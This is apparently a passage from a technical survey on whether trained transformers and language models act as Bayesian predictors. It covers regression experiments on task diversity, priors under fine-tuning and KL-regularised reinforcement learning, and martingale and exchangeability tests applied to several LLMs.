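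Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, apply this reasoning to Xie and colleagues' theorem about in-context learning. They take the source from that theorem, which does learn in context, and construct a copy that differs only in swapping the two most likely answers to certain long prompts. Such prompts are so improbable as documents that the copy can be arbitrarily close to the source in KL divergence and still answer them wrongly. The theorem therefore needs the exact fit that Xie and colleagues assume.

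Trained networks can differ in this way too. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on regression, where the Bayesian answer is known in principle. Each context contained up to 50 examples of a linear function of ten variables. The latent variable was the function's weight vector, which had length 1 and so was a point on a sphere. In training, the vectors came only from a cap around a fixed direction. The narrowest cap extended 15° from its centre, and the widest extended 180°, covering the whole sphere.

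Without noise, networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and poorly outside it. With wider caps, they did well everywhere. So a network trained out to 90° and one trained out to 135° can both solve tasks near the centre, but only the second can solve a task at 175°, although neither was trained on tasks that far out.

This is possible because different rules can fit the same training contexts. Ten noise-free examples determine the weight vector. Least squares finds this vector anywhere on the sphere, while a rule that searches only the cap finds it only if it lies there. On training contexts with at least ten examples, both rules have zero error. On shorter contexts the rules perform differently because knowing the cap helps, and networks trained on narrow caps did beat least squares on them.

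Reizinger and colleagues kept the main training data fixed instead. Their transformers learned strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, so a prompt such as "abaa" never occurs in that data. After ordinary training, a network completed such prompts with equal numbers of the two letters 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 random seeds. Two other networks had an extra training signal on these prompts, which helped one match the numbers and hindered the other. All three reached the same test loss, but their completions differed widely. The extra signal caused this difference, so the experiment shows that networks with the same test loss can complete these prompts differently, but not how much ordinarily trained networks vary.

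*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) provides better evidence for that. It reports five training runs per group of tasks, using the same data but different starting weights. Accuracy was stable across runs for numbers of the lengths the networks had practised, but varied considerably for longer numbers, which had appeared only in related tasks. Results on unfamiliar inputs can also fluctuate within a single run. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that, for transformers trained on a limited set of Markov chains, the divergence on familiar sequences always fell with more training, while on unfamiliar ones it rose and fell.

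The correct distribution is unknown for language models, but researchers can compare models with each other. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained from different seeds come to agree faster and more reliably on frequent tokens than on infrequent ones. A rare token isn't the same as a rare context, so this result supports the argument only indirectly.

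### Can a simple function be wrong on one rare context?

Li and Teng's proof uses an artificial predictor that is perfect except after one opening. Ordinary training gives a network no reason to learn such an exception, so a defender of the forward-pass account can reply that real networks are smooth or simple functions and use the same weights on every context. On this view, a network that is right on common contexts can't be arbitrarily wrong on a rare one nearby.

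The coin example shows how much this could help. The earlier network gives heads a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5 after exactly five heads followed by five tails. That error barely raises its average loss. But if the network's predictions depend only on the numbers of heads and tails, it must make the same error after all 252 orderings of five heads and five tails, which together make up 2.6% of ten-toss contexts. The average loss on the eleventh toss then rises by 0.019 bits. Averaged over 256 predictions, the increase is still eight times the average divergence of Feder and Urbanke's network, so the measured loss would rule out this error in that network.

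Smoothness gives a similar argument. Suppose that when the context changes by a distance $d$, the network's probability for an event changes by at most $L_q d$ and the correct probability by at most $L_p d$. For a rare context $c$ at distance $d$ from a common context $c'$,

$$\text{error}(c) \;\le\; \text{error}(c') + (L_q + L_p)\,d$$

This helps only if a common context is nearby and both constants are small. The correct answer can change quickly even if the network is smooth. Changing one toss in a balanced sequence of ten moves the correct prediction from 0.5 to 0.76, and inserting "not" into a question can reverse its answer.

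The reply therefore relies on an extra premise, either that the network is not too sensitive to small changes or that training tends to find simple functions among those with low loss. Neither premise follows from the theorem about expected loss.

Tong and colleagues state such a premise for unfamiliar instructions. They consider how strongly an instruction favours one task over another, and assume that this quantity extends smoothly from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one, along a path through the network's numerical representations of words. Their argument also requires the real network to stay close to this extension. Under these assumptions, an unfamiliar instruction shifts the odds between tasks by a fixed amount, while each example adds evidence for the right task, so enough examples will outweigh the instruction. They note that the training distribution doesn't determine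 the extension, so it has to come from the architecture.

Some evidence suggests that training favours simple functions. Reizinger and colleagues review findings that randomly initialised networks tend to compute low-complexity functions, and that networks learn simple functions before complicated ones. They caution that many of these results rely on simplified models. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* describes training as a trade-off between a predictor's loss and its complexity.

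Feder and Urbanke provide a more direct test. They trained transformers on sequences drawn from an alphabet of 64 symbols, where each symbol stands for a pair of values and each value follows its own Markov chain. They shuffled the symbols' labels, which made the two values dependent. From the training prior alone, they calculated that the Bayesian predictor's loss would remain 2.237 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knew the source. After 1,024 tokens, the gap was 2.299 bits for the exact Bayesian predictor and 2.309 for the transformer.

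A loss of over 2 bits per token for 1,024 tokens means that these sequences are typically more than $2^{2000}$ times as probable under the test source as in training. The density-ratio bound therefore allows almost any error, but the transformer's loss stayed within 0.01 bits of the Bayesian predictor's. The gap was larger in shorter contexts. After 32 tokens, the loss was 0.209 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's for a two-layer network and 0.062 bits higher for four-layer networks. Outside the training distribution, a difference in loss is also no longer a KL divergence, so two predictors can have the same average loss and still make different predictions.

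Other networks fail on unfamiliar contexts even though they may well be smooth. *SSA* (2025) trained transformers on linear functions with coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution. Large coefficients are rare but possible under that distribution, and error rose sharply with coefficient size in every architecture tested. If the examples are noise-free, two points determine a line, so an exact Bayesian would make no error whatever the coefficients. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) finds a similar weakness in models trained on inputs with one fixed pattern of correlations. Such a model can build the pattern into its weights, and its loss at every depth then grows as the test pattern moves away from the training pattern.

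Simplicity can also lead a network away from the Bayesian answer. In Goddard and colleagues' experiment, a Bayesian whose prior covers only the cap must settle on a task inside it. If the cap extends to 135° and the true task is at 175°, the nearest available task is 40° away, which gives a squared error of about 0.47, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The trained transformer had a low error on such tasks because it had not learned the prior of its training data. Goddard and colleagues got consistent results from repeated runs with different starting weights and training tasks. They leave open which prior, if any, would make the transformer Bayesian. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, in *Surprising Deviations from Bayesian View in In-Context Learning*, also found that transformers can generalise to kinds of function absent from training, and that they deviate from the Bayesian predictor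 for the training distribution when they do.

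## Which prior does a trained network reflect?

A network can differ from the Bayesian predictor for its training data and still match the Bayesian predictor for another prior. One reason is that "the training distribution" can mean two things. Suppose someone makes four coins by picking each coin's probability of heads at random between 0 and 1, and gets 0.1, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.85. Every training sequence comes from flipping one of these coins. "The training distribution" could then mean sequences from these four coins, or sequences from any coin the procedure could have made.

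The two readings give different posterior predictives. After ten heads in a row, a Bayesian whose prior covers only the four coins gives another head a probability of 0.84 and never goes above 0.85. A Bayesian whose prior covers every bias gives it 0.92 and moves closer to 1 with each further head.

Training measures the loss on sequences from the four coins, so the theorem implies that the four-coin prior gives the lowest expected loss. It doesn't establish whether trained networks end up with that prior, a question researchers have studied mainly on regression tasks.

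### A finite set of regression tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear functions of eight variables. A task is a vector $w$ of eight weights, and each example pairs a random input $x$ with a target $y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. They drew $M$ weight vectors from a standard normal distribution and kept them fixed. Each training sequence contained 16 examples of one of these $M$ tasks, with new inputs and noise. The network predicted each target from its input and the examples before it. Training minimised squared error, so the best prediction was the mean of the posterior predictive distribution.

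They compared the network with two exact predictors. The first has a prior that covers only the $M$ training tasks. Its estimate of $w$ is an average of the training vectors, weighted by how well each fits the context:

$$\hat w_{\text{finite}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $S_i$ is the sum of task $i$'s squared errors on the examples so far. With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, each extra unit of squared error divides a task's weight by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

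The second predictor has the standard normal distribution as its prior, so it allows for every possible weight vector. Its estimate is ridge regression,

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs seen so far and $y$ lists their targets.

The finite-set predictor and ridge regression can give very different estimates, even with one variable. Suppose the training tasks have slopes of 1 and −1, and the context holds a single example with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$. The finite-set predictor estimates a slope of 0.96 and ridge regression estimates 0.40. After ten such examples, the estimates are 1.00 and 0.49. If the true slope is 0.5, the finite-set predictor now puts nearly all its probability on a wrong slope. It does better when the true slope is 1, which it usually finds within an example or two, faster than ridge regression.

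With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error closely tracked that of the finite-set predictor. The network did as well as possible on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, its error moved towards that of ridge regression, and it did much better than the finite-set predictor on new tasks but worse on the training tasks.

More training on the same tasks should bring the network closer to the finite-set predictor, which has the lowest possible training loss, but this happened only when there were few enough tasks. Raventós and colleagues raised the number of sequences per training step from 256 to 512 and then 1,024, keeping the number of steps at 500,000. With between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, the extra data made the network less like ridge regression. The effect reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and extra data then made the network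 more like ridge regression. When they doubled the number of steps instead, the reversal came at the same point. Even in the shortest of these runs, a network trained on 32,768 tasks saw each task about 3,900 times.

The two predictors converge as $M$ grows, so one of several less interesting explanations is that with so many tasks they are nearly the same. At the threshold, however, the finite-set predictor was still significantly worse on new tasks, including tasks halfway between two training tasks, while the network did as well as ridge regression on them. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of variables doubled, from $2^{14}$ tasks for 8 variables to $2^{15}$ for 16 and $2^{16}$ for 32, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of variables. The gap between the predictors was also clearer with more variables. With about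 a million tasks, the network stayed equally close to ridge regression in all three cases, while the finite-set predictor moved further from it as the number of variables increased.

The network might instead store only approximate versions of the training tasks. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each task in the finite prior with a distribution over similar tasks, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The network still outperformed the predictor that used this blurred prior.

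The network might also need more training. A smaller transformer, whose threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, was trained for up to two million steps. With 1,024 tasks or fewer, it first approached ridge regression and then moved away. The number of steps before this turn grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks, so doubling the tasks delayed the turn by about 40%. With more than 1,024 tasks, the network was still approaching ridge regression when training ended. This break in the trend is evidence against undertraining, though no finite run can exclude a much later turn.

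Whether the networks learn ridge regression depends on the distribution of the training tasks. When the tasks came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one, networks beyond the threshold learned the best predictor for that distribution instead.

### Bayesian for one prior and not for another

Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian, which is correct if the prior is the finite set of training tasks. Beyond the threshold, the network has a higher training loss than the finite-set predictor. The theorem about expected loss can't explain this on its own, because the finite-set predictor minimises that loss. But the network's outputs closely match the Bayesian answer for the distribution that the tasks came from.

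A claim of output match is therefore always about a network together with a prior. A match would mean little if researchers could pick any prior after seeing the predictions. Here the experiment fixed the only two natural candidates in advance, so the match to the second is informative. The match concerns posterior means and is averaged over contexts. The network outputs a single number for each target, so the experiment can't show whether it has the right uncertainty.

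### Mixtures of function classes

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, used sources that first pick a class of function and then pick a function from that class. The Bayesian prediction is

$$\hat y = \beta_1 \hat y_1 + \dots + \beta_m \hat y_m$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the posterior mean if the function belongs to class $i$, and $\beta_i$ is the posterior probability of that class given the examples.

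In one experiment by Panwar and colleagues, the functions were linear in ten variables. The first weight was 3 in one class and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine weights came from a standard normal distribution. The network's error was almost equal to the exact Bayesian predictor's at every prompt length. As a stricter test, they took the network's predictions at 20 new inputs and solved for the weights those predictions implied. These weights were almost identical to the Bayesian predictor's.

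They take this as evidence against the view that a transformer first recognises which class it faces and then solves the problem, because the formula combines the two steps. However, the formula describes outputs, and they say they treated the networks as black boxes. A network could produce these outputs by calculating each $\beta_i$ separately or without calculating any of them.

The source also determined which functions the networks favoured. Panwar and colleagues trained transformers on sums of waves with up to ten frequencies. When every training function could use all ten, a network given only two examples used all the frequencies about equally. They trained another network on ten classes of function, where the first class contained only the lowest frequency and each later class added the next one up. The lowest frequency appeared in all ten classes and the highest in only one, and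 the network favoured low frequencies until it had enough examples. When they made high frequencies more common in training, this bias reversed.

The networks departed from the Bayesian predictor when the training classes were a small sample of the possible ones. Each class consisted of weighted sums of a particular set of ten products, drawn from the 55 pairwise products of ten variables (including squares). There are about 29 billion such sets, and the networks trained on between 10 and 5,000 of them. With ten sets, a network did poorly on functions from other sets. As the number of sets rose, performance improved on unseen sets and got worse on the sets used in training, until the two were almost the same. An exact Bayesian predictor for the training distribution would still have done better on the sets used in training.

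It is less clear here that the networks had moved to the posterior for all 29 billion sets. The exact predictor required too much computation, so Panwar and colleagues compared the networks with two substitutes: a transformer trained on the full range of sets, and the lasso, a regression method that favours solutions with few non-zero weights. The networks performed similarly to these, but that is weaker evidence than the near-identical weights in the first experiment.

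They also repeated the regression experiment of Raventós and colleagues and tracked the error during training. With between 128 and 2,048 tasks, the networks at first did as well on new tasks as on training tasks, and matched ridge regression. They then lost this ability and finished between the two exact predictors. With 4,096 tasks or more, they finished close to ridge regression. So for some training sets, the prior a network reflects depends on when training stops.

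### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the effect of the number of tasks and the forgetting. Their model treats a network's prediction as a weighted average of two Bayesian predictors: a memorising one, whose prior covers only the $D$ training tasks, and a generalising one, whose prior is the distribution those tasks came from. After $N$ training updates, the log odds in favour of the memorising predictor are

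$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \Delta K^{\beta}$$

The first term is evidence from the training data, where $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss on the training tasks is than the other predictor's. The second term is a penalty for complexity. It is the difference between the two predictors' complexities after each is raised to the power $\beta$, with complexity estimated by compressing the predictor's code and data. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so its complexity grows with $D$.

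Early in training the penalty dominates, and the generalising predictor gets most of the weight. The loss term grows with training and eventually overtakes it. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the time of the switch:

$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{\Delta K^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Adding tasks increases the numerator and also shrinks $\Delta L$, because the two predictors become more alike. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, doubling the fraction means the switch happens four times as late. A network trained on a moderate number of tasks would therefore learn to generalise and later lose that ability, while one trained on very many tasks might not reach the switch in any practical run.

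They tested this on linear regression, a classification task, and drawing coloured balls from urns, which is like coin tossing with more than two outcomes. For each setting, they fitted only the three constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to network predictions from part of the range of training times and numbers of tasks. The model also predicted the networks' outputs in the rest of the range. Averaged over many variations in network size, context length and dimension, it accounted for 97% of the variance in regression and agreed with 92% of the classifications. For the urns, the rank correlation was 0.97.

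The model also fits what Raventós and colleagues found about network size. Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted penalty fell as width increased. In the earlier experiments, enlarging the small transformer raised the number of tasks at which it switched to ridge regression. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered that number.

The two groups disagree about what happens beyond the threshold. Raventós and colleagues infer a sharp transition, after which more training moves the network permanently towards ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that training should eventually favour memorising unless the two predictors are almost indistinguishable, and in their urn experiments even networks with many tasks drifted slowly towards memorising. The regression runs don't rule this out, because a network that is still learning gets closer to ridge regression simply as its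 errors shrink, and it might turn towards memorising later.

One limitation of the model is that its weights on the two predictors depend on the amount of training and the number of tasks, but not on the context. A Bayesian unsure which predictor to trust would also learn from the context, and would shift towards the generalising one after seeing examples that fit none of the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the model to sequences from training tasks, where this limitation matters less, and left new tasks for later work.

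They conclude that one should ask under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, since a generalising predictor can be rational if the prior includes a preference for simplicity. This view still calls in-context learning Bayesian, but it changes the population account because the preference comes from the network and how it learns rather than from the training data.

### When the data outweigh the prior

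The choice of prior often matters less as evidence accumulates. *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain how a network trained on artificial data can work on real data from an unknown source.

Suppose an insurer knows how many claims each of 512 drivers made last year and wants to estimate each driver's underlying claim rate. A driver with no claims probably doesn't have a rate of exactly zero, and the best estimate depends on how rates vary among drivers. Cannella and colleagues trained a transformer on artificial datasets of this form. Each dataset had its own distribution of rates, which assigned random weights to ten randomly chosen rates.

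They prove that an exact Bayesian with this artificial prior does well whatever the true distribution of rates is, provided the rates have a known maximum. Compared with someone who knows the true distribution, its extra squared error with $n$ drivers is at most of order

$$\frac{\log^3 n}{n(\log\log n)^2}$$

which is within a factor of $\log n$ of the best that any method can guarantee. The result holds because the prior puts enough weight near every possible distribution, so the posterior concentrates around the true one as data arrive. The four-coin prior doesn't have this property, because it rules out every other coin.

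The theorem concerns the exact Bayesian predictor, so it applies to a transformer only if the transformer comes close to that predictor. Cannella and colleagues trained transformers on sources with 2, 5 or 10 possible distributions, for which the exact Bayesian prediction is easy to compute. They chose distributions on which the exact Bayesian still made sizeable errors, and the networks' predictions were close to its predictions compared with the size of those errors. With so few possibilities, these networks reflected the finite training set, as the regression networks did with up to 64 tasks.

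On datasets longer than those in training, the error fell further but then levelled off. The architecture seems to be the cause. Like the network that Müller and colleagues tested with only heads, this transformer has no information about position, and its estimate for a driver depends only on that driver's count and the proportion of each count in the dataset. A network trained on 512 drivers therefore gives the same estimates for 1,024 drivers as for 512 when the proportions are the same.

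Cannella and colleagues model this with a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood of the context $c$ is raised to a power $\alpha$ below 1:

$$p_\alpha(z \mid c) \;\propto\; p(z)\; p(c \mid z)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{training length}}{\text{test length}}$$

Suppose such a network was trained on sequences of ten tosses of the coins with heads probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and now receives 12 heads and 8 tails. Bayes' rule gives odds of $4^4$, or 256 to 1, in favour of the 0.8 coin. With $\alpha = 1/2$ the odds are only 16 to 1, which would be correct after six heads and four tails. The network then predicts heads with probability 0.76 instead of 0.80.

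To test the model, they compared the outputs of the networks trained on a few distributions with tempered predictors for a range of values of $\alpha$. The fit was closest, and extremely good, when $\alpha$ was about equal to the ratio of the lengths. So on long inputs these networks still reflected their training prior, but gave each observation less weight than Bayes' rule requires. The explanation doesn't apply to typical language models, which have information about position and whose predictions can depend on the order of examples.

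### Fine-tuning on chosen examples

Developers usually train a language model further after it has learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on chosen examples, such as questions with good answers, and again minimise log loss. The average loss still splits into entropy and KL divergence, but the average is now over the fine-tuning examples.

Suppose someone fine-tunes the two-coin network on sequences of which 90% come from the 0.8 coin. After one head, the prediction with the lowest loss is now 0.78 instead of 0.68. If the network learns this, it is as Bayesian as before but has a different prior, and it will be less accurate on the original mixture.

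When a language model is fine-tuned, the new population is the text that the writers of the examples chose to write. If they always answer confidently, confident answers minimise the loss even when the facts are uncertain. For contexts unlike the fine-tuning examples, the same bounds apply as for any other change in distribution.

### Treating a reward as evidence

Reinforcement learning changes the objective itself. The model writes a response $x$, a reward function gives it a score $r(x)$, and training raises the expected score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. If the expected score were the only objective, the best policy would be to put all the probability on the highest-scoring response. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$:

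$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]$$

(This $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with the earlier ones.) To find the optimum, define

$$\pi^{*}(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for $\pi_0$ and substituting into the objective gives

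$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^{*})$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^{*}$.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this optimum has the form of Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ takes the place of the likelihood, and the "evidence" is the assumption that the model is optimal for the reward. Training approximates the posterior by searching for the closest distribution that the network can represent, which is called variational inference. On this view the penalty is essential to the objective, because without it there is no prior and the model collapses onto a few responses. This view also distinguishes cases where developers define the wrong target from cases where training does not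 reach it.

In one special case, the update is ordinary conditioning. If a developer wants a model never to swear, they can set the probability of every response that contains a swear word to zero and rescale the rest, which gives the original distribution conditioned on the response containing no swear words. But this conditions on a property of the response, and that property is not evidence about whether the response is true.

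The same problem arises with any reward that doesn't reliably favour correct answers. Suppose the two-coin model has seen one head and must answer "heads" or "tails" for the next toss. It starts with the correct probability of 0.68 for "heads". Its raters prefer the word "heads", so they give that answer a reward of 1 and "tails" a reward of 0.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Probability of answering "heads" at the optimum | True probability of heads |
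|---|---|---|
| original model | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.99998 | 0.68 |

Each row is a correct Bayes' rule calculation, yet the model gets less accurate as the penalty weakens. A posterior is accurate when the prior and the likelihood describe how the data arose. Here the "likelihood" describes what the raters like, which carries no information about the coin. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (September 2026) derives the same optimum and calls $e^{r/\beta}$ a pseudo-likelihood. It describes the target as a posterior that developers design by choosing the reward and $\beta$, rather than one that the data supply.

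Rewarding correct answers doesn't solve this. Suppose the reward is 1 when the answer matches the next toss and 0 otherwise. "Heads" then has an expected reward of 0.68 and "tails" 0.32, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the optimum gives "heads" a probability of 0.81. The model is overconfident because always choosing the likelier answer earns more reward than choosing each answer as often as it is right. A developer could instead ask the model to state a probability and score it by log loss. That would reward accurate probabilities, but the accuracy would come from the choice of reward, not from the Bayesian form of the optimum.

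Some of what the original model learned does survive. For any two responses $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(a)}{\pi^{*}(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

If training reaches the optimum, two responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the original model. The population account of the original model therefore still explains how the tuned model chooses between them.

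In practice, training may not reach the target that Korbak and colleagues' result describes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the result as only suggestive about practice because it concerns the limit of training, and notes that an explicit KL penalty often gives similar results to stopping training early at the same KL divergence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* compares two common training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on a four-billion-parameter language model. Their updates pointed in almost exactly the same direction when the sampled responses stayed close to the original model. Without that restriction, the cosine similarity between the updates fell to between 0.11 and 0.36, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, so at least one of the algorithms must not have been moving straight toward their shared target.

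The reward is also uncertain. Korbak and colleagues cite studies in which people comparing responses agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time, so there may be no single preference for the reward to represent.

Reinforcement learning can also affect in-context learning. The September 2026 paper notes that adding examples to the prompt often fails to help DeepSeek-R1, which was trained heavily with reinforcement learning to reason at length, and can make its answers worse. The paper suggests that this training used prompts without examples, so the model never learned to use them under the new objective. That would be another change of population, in the contexts rather than the answers, but the paper doesn't test this explanation. Its experiments measure update directions and accuracy on mathematics problems, and Korbak and colleagues' argument is purely theoretical, so neither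 paper provides evidence that a tuned model's probabilities match how often its answers are right.

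## Do language models' predictions fit together as a Bayesian's must?

One prediction can't show whether a language model is Bayesian, because for any single prediction there is some prior that would produce it. Suppose a model has seen ten heads in a row and gives another head a probability of 0.1. A Bayesian who was certain from the start that the coin lands heads 10% of the time would make the same prediction, even though it looks like a failure to learn from evidence. In the regression experiments, researchers knew which priors to compare a network with, but nobody knows the prior of a language model trained on web text.

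Comparing a model's outputs on several contexts can test whether it is Bayesian, because a Bayesian's predictions on different contexts all come from the same prior. But the test needs an assumption about the latent variable, because without one every language model trivially counts as Bayesian. Multiplying a model's next-token probabilities gives a probability for every possible sequence. A Bayesian could take the entire sequence as its latent variable and these probabilities as its prior. Each new token would then rule out the sequences that don't have it at that position, and the Bayesian's predictions would exactly match the model's.

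Researchers make the claim testable by using data such as coin tosses, which are independent given the latent variable. A Bayesian who believes in this independence must make predictions that satisfy certain relations, whatever the prior.

### Exchangeability and the martingale property

A predictor is exchangeable if reordering the observations never changes their joint probability:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = p(x_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, x_{\sigma(n)})$$

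for every length $n$ and every reordering $\sigma$. Checking this takes several forward passes. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.5 before any tosses, 0.6 after a head and 0.5 after a tail. Each number is reasonable by itself. But the model then gives head-tail a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and tail-head a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no prior over coins can produce both.

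The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that exchangeability is all that such a prior requires. If an infinite sequence of observations is exchangeable, then under mild conditions there is a latent variable $\theta$ with a prior $\pi$ such that

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \theta)\; \pi(\theta)\, d\theta$$

for every $n$. The converse is easy, since the order of the factors in a product doesn't matter. For infinite sequences, exchangeability is therefore both necessary and sufficient for the predictions to be those of a Bayesian who treats the observations as independent given $\theta$. The theorem can fail for finite sequences. If someone draws both balls from a bag with one red and one black ball, the two orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But they never match, whereas two tosses of a coin with any unknown bias match at least half the time.

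De Finetti's theorem concerns predictions only, so a lookup table could satisfy it too.

The martingale property is a weaker condition. It requires that the prediction for an observation further ahead is the same as the prediction for the next one:

$$p(X_{n+k} = x \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = p(X_{n+1} = x \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

To predict further ahead, the model generates the observations in between from its own predictions and averages over the possibilities. These generated observations contain no information about the coin, so they shouldn't change the forecast on average. This is the martingale property, and it follows from exchangeability because swapping observations $n+1$ and $n+k$ leaves the joint probability unchanged.

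For the coins with probabilities of heads of 0.8 and 0.2, the posterior predictive probability of heads after one head is 0.68. It rises to 0.765 if the next toss is heads and falls to 0.5 if it is tails. The average is 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68, as the martingale property requires. The network that reads only the last toss also predicts 0.68 after a head, but its average prediction after generating one more toss is 0.68 × 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.56, which violates the property. That network is perfectly calibrated on its training data, so this test detects a fault that calibration misses, and it doesn't require the prior.

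A predictor whose forecasts never change on average can still give different probabilities to the same tosses in a different order. For example, a predictor might start with a 0.5 probability of heads, move to 0.6 after a first head or 0.4 after a first tail, and ignore every later toss. Its forecasts never change on average, but it gives head-head-tail a probability of 0.12 and tail-head-head a probability of 0.08.

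| Predictor | Martingale property | Exchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| exact Bayesian for the two coins | yes | yes |
| always gives 0.5 | yes | yes |
| learns from the first toss only | yes | no |
| reads the last toss only | no | no |

If predictions violate the martingale property, no prior over coins could have produced them, but satisfying it doesn't guarantee that such a prior exists. Neither test requires accurate predictions. A predictor that always gives 0.5 passes both even when the coin is biased, because its predictions match those of a Bayesian who is certain the coin is fair.

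### Six language models and three kinds of data

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives a practical reason to care about the martingale property. Suppose a company is testing a headache drug on 100 patients and has results for 50. It has a language model generate results for the other 50 many times, and uses the average result to decide whether to continue the trial. If the model violates the martingale property, the generated results change the forecast even though they add no information about the drug.

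The property also lets us divide uncertainty into two parts. When it holds, a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob shows that the model's predictions settle down as it generates more data. The value they settle on plays the role of $\theta$, and its spread across repeated runs measures the uncertainty that more data could remove. The remaining uncertainty comes from the randomness of the tosses themselves. Aswadi and colleagues used the same idea to recover a transformer's implied posterior from long continuations.

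Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3 in two sizes, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are a historical record and don't establish how models from 2025 or 2026 behave. The data were of three kinds:

- Coin tosses, with a probability of heads of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.
- Numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1.
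- Short patient records in words, in which half the patients had a fever, and the disease affected 70% of those with a fever and 30% of those without.

In the first two experiments, the prompt listed 20, 50 or 100 observations, and the model continued the list. The model generated 200 continuations in each setting, each half or twice as long as the observed data. The prompts described the observations as independent and drawn from the same distribution, so a Bayesian who believed the prompt would make exchangeable predictions.

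One test statistic compares the two halves of each continuation. If there are $J$ continuations of length $m$ and $z_i^{(j)}$ is the $i$-th generated value in continuation $j$, it is

$$T_1 = \frac{2}{Jm} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \sum_{i=1}^{m/2} \left( z_i^{(j)} - z_{i+m/2}^{(j)} \right)$$

With heads as 1 and tails as 0, a model that generates 50% heads in the first half and 60% in the second has a $T_1$ of −0.1. Under the martingale property, the expected value of $T_1$ is zero. A second statistic compares how strongly a generated value is related to the next value and to one several places later. The two relationships must be equally strong if the coin's bias is the only link between the values.

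Chance alone moves both statistics away from zero. Falck and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure on an exact Bayesian with a uniform prior, and counted a model as deviating if its result fell outside the range containing 95% of the Bayesian's results. The choice of prior mattered little. With 50 observed tosses, switching to a prior that strongly favours tails moved the limits of the range by only about 0.0001.

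On coin tosses with short continuations, most models stayed within the range. The smaller GPT-3 model, which has little ability to learn in context, fell outside it, and GPT-4 did too in some settings. With 200 continuations of 25 tosses, sampling noise alone moves $T_1$ by up to about 0.03 in either direction, so the test would not detect a smaller drift.

Deviations became more frequent when the continuations were twice as long as the data. In another test, Llama 2 and Mistral were given 100 tosses and generated 1,000 more. Both drifted further from the Bayesian's range as the share of ones kept rising. The observed tosses were reshuffled for each continuation, so an unlucky order doesn't explain the drift.

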